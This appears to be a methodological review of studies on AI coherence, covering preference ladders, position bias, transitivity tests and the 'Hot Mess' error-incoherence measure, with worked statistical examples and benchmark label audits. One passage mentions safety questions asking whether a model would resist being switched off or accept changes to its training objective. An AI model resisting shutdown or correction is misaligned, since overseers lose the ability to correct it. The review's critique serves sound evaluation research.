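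The averages of 99.0% for GPT-5.4 without reasoning, 95.9% for Llama 3.1 8B and 90.8% for Ministral 3B also make the models look more alike than they are. GPT-5.4 ordered 70 of the 100 ladders without a mistake, while Llama managed 34 and Ministral 12. These counts are more informative than the averages if comprehension matters for the whole ladder, where one confusing step can spoil 30 curves.

To test understanding of the choices themselves, researchers could show a model a step next to one of the 30 statements, exactly as before, but ask it to rate the severity of the recession in Option A on a fixed scale. If its win rates dip at some steps, misreading those steps is a likely cause if the ratings dip there too, and an unlikely one if the ratings keep rising.

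### What strict monotonicity rewards

A flat curve passes the strict monotonicity test because it never falls. A model therefore passes if it picks the comparison statement against all seven steps, which gives 0% each time, or always answers "A", which gives 50% each time. This matters most for Opus 4.6, whose average win rate stays notably flat across the steps. With reasoning, it has the highest strict monotonicity of all 16 configurations and the smallest share of curves with an upward trend. Since 80.1% of its curves pass and only 58.0% show a trend, at least 22% pass without any detectable response to the steps. By contrast, at least 61% of GPT-5.4 Nano's curves without reasoning show an upward trend but fail because of a dip.

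A flat curve can be coherent, because a model should give the same answer at every step if the comparison statement is much better or much worse than everything on the ladder. But such a curve gives little evidence of whether the model responds to the steps, and models with more extreme preferences will produce more of them. Researchers could avoid this problem by scoring only the curves in which a model's choice changes at least once.

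Decisive models also have an advantage when answers vary at random. Suppose a model values two neighbouring steps equally and gives 20 independent answers about each. If it picks each step over the comparison statement half the time, the higher step has a 44% chance of getting fewer wins than the lower one, which counts as a failure. The chance falls to 15% if the model picks each step 99% of the time, and to zero if it always does.

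In this experiment, however, the 20 answers were hardly independent, because the models ran at temperature 0, the setting with the least randomness. At that setting, a model gives its most likely answer every time, apart from small technical variations, so repeating the same prompt ten times gives almost no more information than running it once (answers that follow a long chain of reasoning may vary more). The 20 answers therefore amount to about two, one for each order of the options, and most win rates will be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model with a 51% chance of choosing an option appears to prefer it as strongly as a model with a 99% chance.

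Repetition of this kind also makes the statistics look more certain than they are. When an option wins 20 out of 20 independent trials, a standard 95% interval for its true win rate runs from 84% to 100%, compared with 34% to 100% when it wins 2 out of 2. The trend test treats the 20 answers as independent observations, so it probably finds too many significant trends.

The base version of GLM-4.5, which was trained only to predict text, reached only 10.1% on strict monotonicity, although 87.4% of its curves show an upward trend. The scoring method may explain the low result. For this model, the researchers used the probabilities of the two answer letters. Exact probabilities rarely tie, so a dip too small to change the model's answer at temperature 0 can make a curve fail.

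Part of the gain from reasoning may also come from flatter curves. In all three GPT-5.4 sizes, strict monotonicity rose with reasoning while the share of curves with an upward trend fell. The researchers also predicted held-out choices from the step and the comparison statement, then repeated this with the step labels shuffled. The difference in accuracy shows how much the steps help. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, predictions for Nano without reasoning scored 0.854, against 0.615 with shuffled labels, a difference of 0.24. With reasoning, the difference was 0.26. For GPT-5.4 it rose from 0.18 to 0.22, and for Mini it fell from 0.26 to 0.25. The maximum score of 1 limits how much these differences can grow, but they suggest that reasoning changes how models respond to the steps less than the gains of 17 to 33 points imply.

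Slightly more of Llama 3.1 8B's curves trend upward than GPT-5.4's, so Llama didn't beat GPT-5.4 on coherence by ignoring the steps and producing flat curves. Its higher coherence is still evidence against a simple link between capability and coherence.

Ajayi and colleagues also argue that noisy preferences would produce dips evenly across topics. Without reasoning, strict monotonicity instead ranged from 38% for personal freedom to 68% for life and species. But in a Thurstone model, the same amount of noise causes more reversals where options are closer in value, so noise could also produce uneven dips. The topic scores also rest on very few ladders: three for personal freedom, four for life and species, and one for religion.

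### Size and distillation

GPT-5.4's within-ladder accuracy rises with size, from Nano to Mini to the standard model, both with and without reasoning. But Mini's strict monotonicity is 13 points higher than the standard model's without reasoning and 16 points higher with it. The researchers suggest that this may be due to distillation, which trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs, but they didn't test this explanation.

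Whether or not Mini was distilled, distillation is a problem for any comparison by size, because such comparisons assume that a small model shows what a large one would be like with less capacity. A distilled model may have inherited the large model's grasp of common questions, which would make the effect of size on coherence look smaller than it is. Or it may have learned to copy the large model's consistent answers without the understanding behind them, and so look coherent on familiar prompts and erratic on new ones. Parameter counts can't distinguish these cases, and benchmark scores help only partly, since distillation can raise them too.

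A cleaner test would use models of several sizes that one team trained on the same data without having them imitate a larger model. It would also include distilled versions of the small models, and comparing the two kinds of small model would show what distillation adds. The present evidence is thinner than 16 configurations suggest, because six of them belong to the GPT-5.4 family.

### Position bias in choices with consequences

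Wang and colleagues gave each model 900 pairs of Quora-style questions and 720 pairs of work tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark. They randomized the order of each pair, and the model had to start on whichever question or task it chose. To save money, the researchers cut off replies to the work tasks after 300 tokens, but the models had no way of knowing this would happen.

This randomisation stops position bias from favouring any particular option, but the bias then causes cycles. The researchers express both preferences and position bias in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, in which a lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of the time. If a model values three questions at 800, 400 and 0 and has no position bias, it will produce a cycle in 1.6% of cases. Wang and colleagues estimate that Llama 3.3 70B has a bias of 483 points towards the first option on the Quora-style questions.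 With that bias and the same values, the model would pick the better of two neighbouring questions only 69% of the time on average and produce a cycle in about 12% of cases.

Some evidence suggests that position bias is a sign of poor comprehension. Models that reason before answering had an average bias of 94 points on questions and 101 on tasks, compared with 230 and 417 for models that don't. On tasks, Llama 3.3 70B's bias was equivalent to odds of 257 to 1 in favour of the first option. The task descriptions are longer than the questions, and Wang and colleagues suggest that length may strengthen the bias toward whatever comes first or last. A model that loses track of two long descriptions might well choose by position instead.

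Other figures don't fit this explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model in the sample, had a bias of only 71 points on questions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, a far stronger model, had 284. DeepSeek V3's bias was 374 points on questions and almost zero on the longer tasks. Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second option on questions and the first on tasks. Position bias can come from a failure to read, a habit learned in training or a way of breaking ties, so on its own it is weak evidence about comprehension.

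Removing the strongly biased models weakens the link between capability and cycle rate. On questions, the correlation across all 20 models was −0.67. Wang and colleagues excluded models with a bias of at least 200 points, enough to make a model choose its favoured position 76% of the time when the options are equally good. Among the remaining 14 models, the correlation was −0.60. The rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models and so gives less weight to extreme cases, was −0.43. Unrelated data would produce a correlation at least this strong 13% of the time (p = 0.13). On the work tasks, 13 models remained and the correlation was −0.25 (p = 0.42).

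Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered result. They argue that intransitive choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent values. This is reasonable for judging how far a user can rely on a model's choices, since a model that follows position is unreliable whatever the reason. But if intransitive choices are meant as evidence about a model's goals, their cause matters, because position bias is no evidence of what the model is trying to achieve.

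All six models that the filter removes from the question experiment answer without reasoning, which leaves 11 reasoning models and only 3 others. In the full sample, the six weakest models don't reason and the six strongest do, so some of the original trend may reflect reasoning rather than capability itself, and the filter weakens both effects at once. For tasks, the filtered correlation of −0.25 comes from only 13 models and is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.70 to 0.35. The data therefore can't settle whether there is a link among models with little position bias.

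The unfiltered trend held with six other capability measures, including a graduate-level science test and the models' release dates. The correlations ranged from −0.64 to −0.82 for questions and from −0.41 to −0.63 for tasks.

### Checking the premise first

Buchanan and Foster avoid one difficulty of the ladders by starting each test from the model's own choices. Their transitivity test counts a set of three portfolios only if the model's first two choices form a chain, such as A over B and B over C, because otherwise no answer to the third question could contradict them. They then check whether the model also ranks A over C. Continuity requires that if a portfolio gradually changes from worse than a reference to better than it, the model be indifferent at some point in between. They test this only after the model has ranked the two endpoints on opposite sides of the reference.

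When a test's premise has been verified, a failure means that the model contradicted its own choices, not an order supplied by researchers or another model. A model that chooses at random produces a cycle in 25% of all triples, but it fails this test 50% of the time because only half of its triples contain a chain. Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.857 means that it contradicted itself in about one chain out of seven. Comparing that failure rate with a cycle rate out of all triples, such as the one Mazeika and colleagues report, would make Haiku look worse than it is.

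Verifying the premises doesn't show that a model understands the question. The model that mistakes the standard deviation for a second return would still form chains and complete them correctly. Also, because each model's answers determine which triples count, the models no longer take quite the same test.

The study's more relevant tests of comprehension have a nearly objective answer. When one portfolio has both a higher expected return and a lower risk, any cautious investor should take it. All 12 models passed this test every time. But a model passes if it is more likely to choose the better portfolio by any margin, averaged over both positions. Buchanan and Foster also estimate how strongly each model responds to differences in value. Their estimates imply that when one portfolio returns 6% with a standard deviation of 10% and the other returns 5% with a standard deviation of 15%, Gemma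 4 31B picks the better one about 90% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 52%, so Llama gets the same perfect score as Gemma while being close to guessing.

The researchers also offered models two identical portfolios. A score of 1 means that a model splits its choices evenly between the labels, and 0 means that it always picks the same one. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.000, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.836. Poor reading can't explain why GPT-4o and Sonnet favour one label so consistently, since there is no difference between the portfolios to misread and both models reliably reject inferior ones. They have to pick one, and they break the tie the same way almost every time. Llama's high score probably means that all its leanings are weak, including its leaning towards a position.

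The same weakness raises Llama's score on a test that adds a clearly inferior third portfolio and checks whether the odds between the original two stay the same. Llama 3.1 8B scored highest of the 12 models, at 0.920, and Gemma 4 31B lowest, at 0.122. Among the seven open models, those that respond more strongly to value score lower on this test, with only Gemma 2 and Qwen 3 8B out of order. If a model's odds hardly depend on anything, they will hardly change when a third option appears. Tests like this favour indecisive models, whereas strict monotonicity favours decisive ones, so the choice of test can change which of two models looks more coherent.

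### Keeping only what every model understands

An obvious remedy is to test every model's comprehension of each option and keep only the options on which all of them pass. The models then answer the same questions, and a difference in preference cycles is much harder to attribute to misreading. This also makes a weak model a fair point of comparison.

If Ajayi and colleagues kept only the ladders that every model ordered without a mistake, at most 12 of the 100 would remain, because the weakest model, Ministral 3B, made mistakes on the rest. This could remove whole topics, since religion has only one ladder and romantic relationships between humans and AIs have three. Leaving out Ministral would help only a little, because Nemotron 3 Super, a much larger model, ordered just 20 ladders perfectly with reasoning on.

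A model could also pass the test on some descriptions by luck. A weak model might understand 120 of 200 descriptions and guess about the other 80. If researchers ask one factual question with two possible answers about each description, then repeat it with the answers swapped, the model will guess right both times for about 20 of those 80. It would then pass on 140 descriptions, one in seven of which it doesn't understand. A strong model that understands all 200 has no such errors, so the comparison would still favour it. Asking a second factual question about each description, again in both orders, would reduce the lucky passes to about 5 out of 125.

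If the filter keeps only options that every model can read without trouble, many of the remaining choices are also likely to be easy, and every model will choose consistently. Buchanan and Foster's tests with inferior portfolios, for example, produced 12 perfect scores and so could not rank the models. A null result on such items could mean that capability doesn't affect coherence, or that the items are too easy to reveal an effect.

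Researchers could instead keep all the ladders that each model understands, which would leave 70 for GPT-5.4 without reasoning and 34 for Llama 3.1 8B. This saves more data, but the two models would no longer face the same options, and GPT-5.4's extra ladders would probably be harder. Researchers could therefore compare the models on the ladders that both understand and report GPT-5.4's results on the rest separately. The separate results matter because strong models may have preferences that weaker ones can't form about options that only strong models can follow, such as policies with delayed or indirect effects.

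## Does a model's accuracy fix how incoherent its errors look?

Hägele and colleagues measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance, using exam questions and software tests, which have right answers. They call this share "independent of the magnitude of error". If so, researchers could use it to compare a strong model with a weak one that makes many more mistakes.

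For tasks that a model either passes or fails, accuracy partly determines how incoherent the model's errors look. On a single test, error-incoherence equals the pass rate. Over many tests, accuracy only sets an upper limit on error-incoherence.

### The formula and its versions

On each question, a model's average error over repeated attempts splits into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

For a set of questions, they add up the variances and the errors separately, then divide:

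error-incoherence = sum of the variances / sum of the errors

Because adding comes before dividing, each question counts in proportion to the model's error on it. A question the model always gets right doesn't count.

They use three versions of this formula, each of which measures error differently. The unit-test version is for SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in software projects. A unit test is a small automatic check of one thing the code should do. Each attempt scores 1 for every test it passes and 0 for every test it fails, and the error is the average squared distance between these scores and a perfect score of all ones.

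The Brier version is for multiple-choice questions. It adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gives each option and the ideal (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). If the model only names a letter, that letter counts as having a probability of 1.

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) version uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right option, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Hägele and colleagues use it for their main multiple-choice results. They also tried scoring each answer as right or wrong, but they don't compute error-incoherence that way. When a model's most frequent answer is wrong, a different answer is sometimes right, so variance lowers the error, and bias and variance no longer add up to the total error across questions.

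### From one test to many

Suppose a model passes a unit test with probability p. Its average outcome is p and a perfect outcome is 1, so the formula gives:

- error = 1 − p
- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)

Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, the model's pass rate. This follows from the formula, but Hägele and colleagues do not claim it. A model that passes a test on 24 of 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of exactly 0.8 on that test, and one that passes on 29 has an error-incoherence of about 0.97.

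A critic asked in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* whether anyone should feel reassured by a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which the measure would rate as almost completely incoherent. A member of the Hot Mess team replied that this would be a much better position, because the model's bad behaviour would probably not be consistent between runs. But a model that passes any test 99.9% of the time has about the same figures, with a variance of 0.000999 and a squared bias of 0.000001, so its high incoherence score on that test only reflects how rarely it fails.

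Over several tests, error-incoherence is the average of the pass rates, weighted by the failure rates. (On SWE-bench, tests in a task with many tests also count for less, because the researchers first average the error within each task.) Each row of this constructed example describes a model that passes 80% of ten tests on average:

| Pass rates on the ten tests | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
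|---|---|---|---|
| 80% on each | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 100% on five, 60% on five | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| 95% on eight, 20% on two | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.35 |
| 100% on eight, 0% on two | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |

The four models are equally accurate, but their error-incoherence ranges from 0 to 0.8. If A is the average pass rate and V is the variance of the pass rates from one test to another, then

error-incoherence = A − V/(1 − A)

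V can't be negative, so error-incoherence can't exceed the model's accuracy, A. It equals A only when all the tests are equally hard for the model. A model that passes 30% of its tests can have an error-incoherence of at most 0.3, while one that passes 90% can have any value from 0 to 0.9.

### Multiple-choice questions

With four options, error-incoherence also depends on which wrong answers the model gives. Under the Brier version, a model that names a single letter and is right with probability p has an error-incoherence of p if all its wrong answers fall on one option, and (1 + 2p)/3 if they are spread evenly over the three wrong options. A model that guesses at random is right a quarter of the time, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

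This simple relation doesn't hold for the KL version. When a model answers with a letter, the formula gives a value of about 1 whenever the most frequent answer is right. This happens because Hägele and colleagues replace each probability of zero, which has no logarithm, with about one in a trillion. They then average the logarithms over the attempts, which gives almost all the weight to the most frequent answer. If that answer is right, the bias nearly vanishes and variance accounts for almost all of the error. Over a set of questions, the KL version is roughly how often the model gives an answer other than its most frequent one, divided by how often it is wrong.

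| Share of right answers | Brier, one wrong option | Brier, wrong answers spread evenly | KL, one wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Hägele and colleagues report the same qualitative trends for the KL and Brier versions of their incoherence measure, which is some evidence that their results don't depend on one formula. But on a single question both versions rise towards 1 as the model gets better, so their agreement doesn't rule out an effect of accuracy.

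The Brier and KL versions also treat unusable answers differently. When the researchers' program couldn't read a reply from a Llama 3 or Gemma 3 model, they recorded 25% for each option. Such a reply counts for three-eighths as much error as a wrong letter under the Brier version, but only about a twentieth as much under the KL version. Hägele and colleagues note that the two scores differ slightly for these model families.

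Neither relation covers the main results for Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, because Hägele and colleagues asked these models for a probability for each option. Suppose a model assigns 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the others on every attempt. Its answers never vary, so all of its error is bias and its error-incoherence is 0, even though it always rates the right option as most likely. If a model with the same uncertainty had to pick a letter instead, its errors would look erratic rather than systematic.

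### Is the measure independent of the error rate?

In some settings, a model can become more accurate while the shares of its error due to bias and variance stay the same. If each of a player's darts lands half as far from the bullseye as before, in the same direction, the squared bias and the variance both fall to a quarter, so the share of each is unchanged. Pass-or-fail errors can't shrink this way, because a model can reduce its error on a test only by failing less often, and that changes p.

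Suppose a weak model passes each of ten tests 40% of the time and a strong model passes each 80% of the time. The strong model is more consistent by any ordinary standard. Its variance is 0.16, against 0.24 for the weak model, and two of its attempts at the same test agree 68% of the time, against 52%. But its error is two-thirds lower than the weak model's while its variance is only one-third lower, so its error-incoherence, which is variance divided by error, is 0.8 rather than 0.4.

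This helps explain how two groups can disagree about the same answers. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, re-analysed the raw data from the Hot Mess experiments and found that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend. Their own measure, unlike error-incoherence, doesn't divide by the error. They ask each model the same question 20 times, and another model sorts the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. On their 175 questions, models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Their measure shows whether a model contradicts itself, while error-incoherence describes only its mistakes, so a model can contradict itself very rarely even if almost all its mistakes are scattered.

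In the forum discussion, a member of the Hot Mess team argued that AI companies work hard to reduce overall error rates but put no meaningful pressure on how the errors divide into bias and variance. On pass-or-fail tasks, it is hard to reduce the error rate without changing that division. Training that raises a model's pass rate on a test from 50% to 90% raises its error-incoherence on that test from 0.5 to 0.9. Over a whole set of tests, the change in error-incoherence depends on whether the model improves a little everywhere or masters some tests and keeps failing others.

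Accuracy can't explain every result in the paper, however. Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rises on questions where models reason for longer, and models are less accurate on those questions. Lower accuracy alone would reduce the Brier version, so something else must be raising it. For example, the wrong answers might be more widely scattered, or fewer of the long questions might be ones the model gets wrong every time.

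### Why the errors left on easy questions look systematic

When a model does well on a set of questions, its score depends on the few it still gets wrong. Suppose that on 98 of 100 questions, successive models improve, and any wrong answers fall on one option. On the other two, every model gives the same "wrong" answer every time.

| Right answers on the 98 questions | Overall accuracy | Error-incoherence, Brier | Error-incoherence, KL |
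|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 58.8% | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 78.4% | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| 95% | 93.1% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 99% | 97.0% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 99.9% | 97.9% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The two questions the models keep getting wrong add little to the total error while the models make many other mistakes. Once the models answer nearly everything else correctly, those two questions account for almost all of the remaining error, so the errors look systematic even though the models have acquired no new bias. Under the Brier version, error-incoherence first rises with accuracy and then falls sharply. Hägele and colleagues report that larger models' errors become more coherent on easy questions and tend to become less coherent on the hardest ones. A few questions that models keep getting wrong could produce part of that pattern.

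A question may be stubborn because the model lacks a particular fact or has a genuine bias. On SWE-bench, the scoring rules can also make a question stubborn. If an attempt reaches the limit of 250 messages or one hour, Hägele and colleagues score the code as though the model had changed nothing. A model that reaches either limit on every attempt therefore fails the same tests each time, and its error counts entirely as bias, regardless of what it was doing when it was cut off.

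### Wrong answer keys

A model may also keep missing a question because the official answer is wrong. Besides bias and variance, the standard decomposition of error has a term for noise in the data, such as wrong labels. Hägele and colleagues set this term to zero for simplicity, which assumes that no label is wrong. If the answer key lists B but the correct answer is C, a strong model that answers C on all 30 attempts is marked wrong every time, with no variance. The formula then attributes the error to the model's bias rather than to the wrong label.

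Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, audited MMLU, which Hägele and colleagues use to compare models of different sizes. Fourteen experts checked 100 questions from each of its 57 subjects, looking for the original sources where they could. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain an error:

| Problem | Share of MMLU questions | Likely effect on a strong model's errors |
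|---|---|---|
| The key gives the wrong option | 1.42% | Look like bias |
| More than one option is correct | 1.54% | Bias if it keeps choosing the unlisted option, variance if it alternates |
| No option is correct | 0.62% | Often variance, because it has no good choice |
| The question is unclear | 2.47% | Either |
| The options are unclear | 0.44% | Either |

Aryo Gema, who led this audit, also co-wrote the Hot Mess paper. Like the audit, that paper uses 100 MMLU questions per subject, which gives small subjects more weight than they have in the full test. Of the 5,700 questions audited, 338 (5.9%) have some flaw and 107 (1.9%) have a wrong answer key. If the Hot Mess set is similar, about two in every hundred of its questions have a wrong answer key, the same proportion as the stubborn questions in the example above.

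Half of the wrong keys are in two subjects, virology (33) and college chemistry (21). When Gema and colleagues scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on the sound virology questions, its accuracy rose from 60% to 91%. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) found a lower rate of flaws in a smaller check. It matched 373 questions from another MMLU sample to the same expert labels, and 9 of them (2.4%) were flawed. The experts' judgments are also uncertain. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement among three annotators was 0.67 on virology, compared with 0.96 on formal logic.

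Wrong answer keys don't always make a model look biased. Gema and colleagues found that some models did at least as well on flawed questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and suggested that these models may have memorised the official answers. A model that repeats a memorised wrong answer is marked correct, so it makes no measured error on that question.

Audits of other benchmarks suggest that the problem grows as models improve. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that in three sets of physics problems from public sources, auditors traced 148 of 152 apparent model errors to the benchmark or its grading program. *From Small to Large* (2026) looked at medical questions on which all twelve tested models were marked wrong. On 94 of them, at least eight models gave the same answer, and the audit faulted the answer key or the question in 59 of those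 cases. But the auditors were AI models, so they may share the tested models' mistakes, and clinicians have not yet reviewed the results.

Some consistent errors are the models' own mistakes rather than faults in the answer key. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up 15 older benchmarks on which models already scored well. On most of them, bad questions or labels caused more than half of the models' failures, but real failures remained. For instance, several models made a systematic error when asked which of two events happened second, naming the first event more than 85% of the time. The rate of bad questions also varies a great deal. Among 270 MMLU questions on high-school mathematics, Vendrow and colleagues found two badly written ones and no wrong keys, although their method misses any flawed question on which every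 model agrees with the key.

Researchers could test how much wrong answer keys matter by recalculating error-incoherence without the questions that Gema and colleagues flagged, since those labels are public. If large models' errors on easy questions then look less systematic, wrong keys caused part of the apparent bias. In benchmarks that experts haven't audited, patterns in models' answers can help find bad labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) used the responses of 114 models to seven benchmarks to identify suspicious questions, and 95% of the 200 most suspicious had a bad label. But removing questions because strong models consistently disagree with the key would also remove errors caused by biases that those models share, so someone who doesn't know the models' answers should check each suspicious question before researchers drop it.

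## What happens when all models get the same tasks, sorted by difficulty?

When every model answers the same questions, a difference between two models can't come from one having a harder test. Hägele and colleagues ran this comparison on several families of open models and sorted the questions by difficulty. They found that larger models' errors were more coherent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose noisily as model size increased.

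### Qwen3 on MMLU and GPQA

The main comparison uses Qwen3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. All sizes have the same architecture and can reason in writing before they answer, so differences between them come mostly from size. The questions came from MMLU and from GPQA, a harder test of graduate-level science. Each model answered every question 30 times, three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples.

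The team sorted the questions by reasoning length, measured as the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in a model's reply. Nearly all of a reply is reasoning, because the answer is a single letter. They averaged the length of the 32-billion model's replies to each question, then divided the questions into equal groups, from the shortest average to the longest.

Accuracy improved with model size, and it improved fastest on the hardest questions. Bias fell at a similar rate in every difficulty group. Variance fell quickly on easy questions but much more slowly on harder ones, and in the hardest group it fell more slowly than bias did.

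Suppose that bias² shrinks in proportion to N^(−a) and variance in proportion to N^(−b), where N is the number of parameters. The ratio of variance to bias² then changes in proportion to N^(a−b). If a is larger than b, error-incoherence rises with size even though both kinds of error are falling. In this constructed example, the large model has ten times as many parameters as the small one:

| Questions | Model | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
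|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Small | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Easy | Large | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.33 |
| Hard | Small | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hard | Large | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The large model has half the small model's bias² in both groups, but its variance is a quarter of the small model's on easy questions and three-quarters on hard ones. On the hard questions, its answers vary less between attempts than the small model's, yet its error-incoherence is higher. A rise in error-incoherence in the hardest group therefore doesn't mean that larger models are more erratic there.

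Error-incoherence depends partly on accuracy, so scores on hard questions can also rise simply because larger models start to solve them. Graham and colleagues calculate that, under the KL version, a model that gives the same wrong answer on eight of nine attempts and the right one once scores 0.125, while a model that is right on eight of nine scores 1.000. The hardest group probably contains most of the questions that weak models get wrong in the same way every time, so part of the rise there may reflect the larger models' success.

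### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

The researchers repeated the experiment with two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3. These are not reasoning models, so they had to be prompted to work through a question before answering. On GPQA, the researchers also left out the solved examples, which show no reasoning, because the models copied their style and answered without reasoning first.

In both families, accuracy again rose strongly with size. On MMLU, error-incoherence in the hardest group rose with size for Qwen3 and Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3, which Hägele and colleagues call the sole exception. On GPQA, they report that error-incoherence in the hardest group tends to rise with size.

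*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* interprets the same plots differently. It accepts the Gemma 3 results as exceptions to the main pattern it claims, that coherence stays level or increases with size, but says the rising Qwen3 slopes look like noise. It also notes that Gemma 3's error-incoherence falls with size in four of the five groups of questions and rises only slightly in the fifth. Each Gemma 3 slope is based on only four model sizes (1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters), so a slight rise is weak evidence of a trend.

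Unreadable replies might also contribute to the Gemma 3 rise. The team scores them as 25% for each option, so a model that often gives them gets the same score on many attempts, which looks like a consistent error. If the smallest models give them most often, those models will appear more coherent than they are, at least under the Brier version.

### Is reasoning length a good measure of difficulty?

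Models are less accurate on questions that they reason about for longer, which is the main reason to use reasoning length as a stand-in for difficulty. But longer reasoning doesn't always mean a harder question. A good model may multiply two long numbers correctly every time, although this takes many steps, and may never correctly recall an obscure date, which takes only one.

GPQA includes human difficulty labels, but the models' average reasoning lengths were similar across the three hardest categories. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the labels are a poor guide to how long a model will reason. It could also mean that reasoning length misses a kind of difficulty that people notice, such as how specialised the required knowledge is.

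A bigger problem is that the groups are based on the reasoning lengths of the 32-billion-parameter model, which is also one of the models being compared. The hardest group contains the questions that were hard for that model, and a smaller model may have struggled with a somewhat different set.

Two hypothetical models each have an error-incoherence of 0.7 on the half of the questions that the model reasons about at length and 0.4 on the other half. Each makes the same amount of error on every question, but the two models disagree about which half one question in five belongs to.

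| Researchers sort by | Group | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model's length | Short reasoning | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Large model's length | Long reasoning | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Small model's length | Short reasoning | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Small model's length | Long reasoning | 0.70 | 0.64 |

In the second row, for instance, the small model reasons at length about 80% of the questions and briefly about the rest, so its score is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.64. When researchers sort questions by the length of the large model's reasoning, the large model looks more coherent on easy questions and less coherent on hard ones, as Hägele and colleagues report for Qwen3. When they sort by the length of the small model's reasoning, the pattern reverses. Neither pattern is caused by size, because the two models are the same by construction.

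How far this explains the real results depends on how closely the models match in which questions take them longest. Hägele and colleagues report that reasoning lengths correlate positively across the Qwen3 sizes and across frontier models from different companies. If the invented models matched on 95% of the questions, the gap in the long-reasoning group would shrink from 0.06 to 0.015, which hardly matters. But the correlation could be positive even if the models matched on far fewer questions, and the match could be especially poor between the smallest model and the largest. Some evidence suggests that the distortion isn't overwhelming. If the hardest group consisted mainly of questions that were unusually hard for the 32-billion-parameter model, that model should have gained least over the smaller ones in that group. Accuracy in fact rose fastest there, though there was also the most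 room to improve.

The team got a different result when it sorted GPQA questions by each Qwen3 model's own average reasoning length. Plotted against length, error-incoherence had nearly the same level and slope for all sizes, although the larger models were more accurate. The two invented models would also match, since each scores 0.4 and 0.7 when the questions are sorted by its own reasoning length. In a regression predicting error-incoherence from both size and length, length had the stronger effect. So the evidence that size affects error-incoherence within Qwen3 comes mostly from the analysis that groups questions by one model's lengths.

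The team has published its code and data, so this is easy to check by sorting the questions by the smallest model's lengths, or by those of a model from another family, and seeing whether the pattern holds. The Gemma 3 and Llama 3 results would be a cleaner test than the Qwen3 results if their questions were sorted by an outside model's lengths.

### Longer reasoning and more scattered errors

Hägele and colleagues consider their results on reasoning length more robust than their results on size. They tested Qwen3 and three models that were at the frontier during the experiments in summer 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. On GPQA, SWE-bench coding tasks and AI safety questions, variance accounted for a larger share of the models' errors in tasks where they reasoned for longer or took more actions.

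On SWE-bench, the three frontier models differed in how much their error-incoherence rose with the number of actions. o4-mini started higher but rose less, while o3-mini started lowest and rose most steeply. The same trend appeared when length was measured by total tokens or reasoning tokens instead of actions. o3-mini, which did badly overall, scored better on tasks where it took more actions, perhaps because it was engaging with them more. This result doesn't fit the idea that longer tasks are harder.

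The safety questions come from Model-Written Evaluations, which asks a model, for example, whether it would accept changes to its training objective or resist being switched off. The researchers count the answer labelled safe as correct. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt at a question about being disconnected, but the researchers chose that question because its variance was among the highest in the set. For the multiple-choice version, they also show only the groups of questions with noticeable trends, and even those were sometimes noisy, so these results are weaker evidence than the ones from GPQA and SWE-bench.

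In an open-ended version, the team removed the answer options, converted each written answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured how widely the 30 answers spread. The spread grew with reasoning length in all but a few cases. This measures only variance, because there is no single correct text to measure bias against.

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought the length result was trivial, since any system makes more mistakes on complex tasks. But more mistakes don't imply that variance makes up a larger share of the error, because a model may make the same mistake every time. Someone replied, agreeing that the length result wasn't very surprising but saying that it would be surprising if variance's share rose with model size.

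### Short and long attempts at the same question

Comparing questions that get long reasoning with questions that get short reasoning mixes the effect of reasoning with the effect of difficulty. To separate them, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. They split a model's answers to each GPQA question into those above and those below the median reasoning length for that question. For each SWE-bench task, they did the same with the number of actions. Both halves contain the same questions, so a difference between them can't come from differences in question difficulty.

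The longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence, while accuracy was similar in both halves. This is possible because, at the same accuracy, wrong answers spread over several options count as more incoherent than wrong answers that all fall on one.

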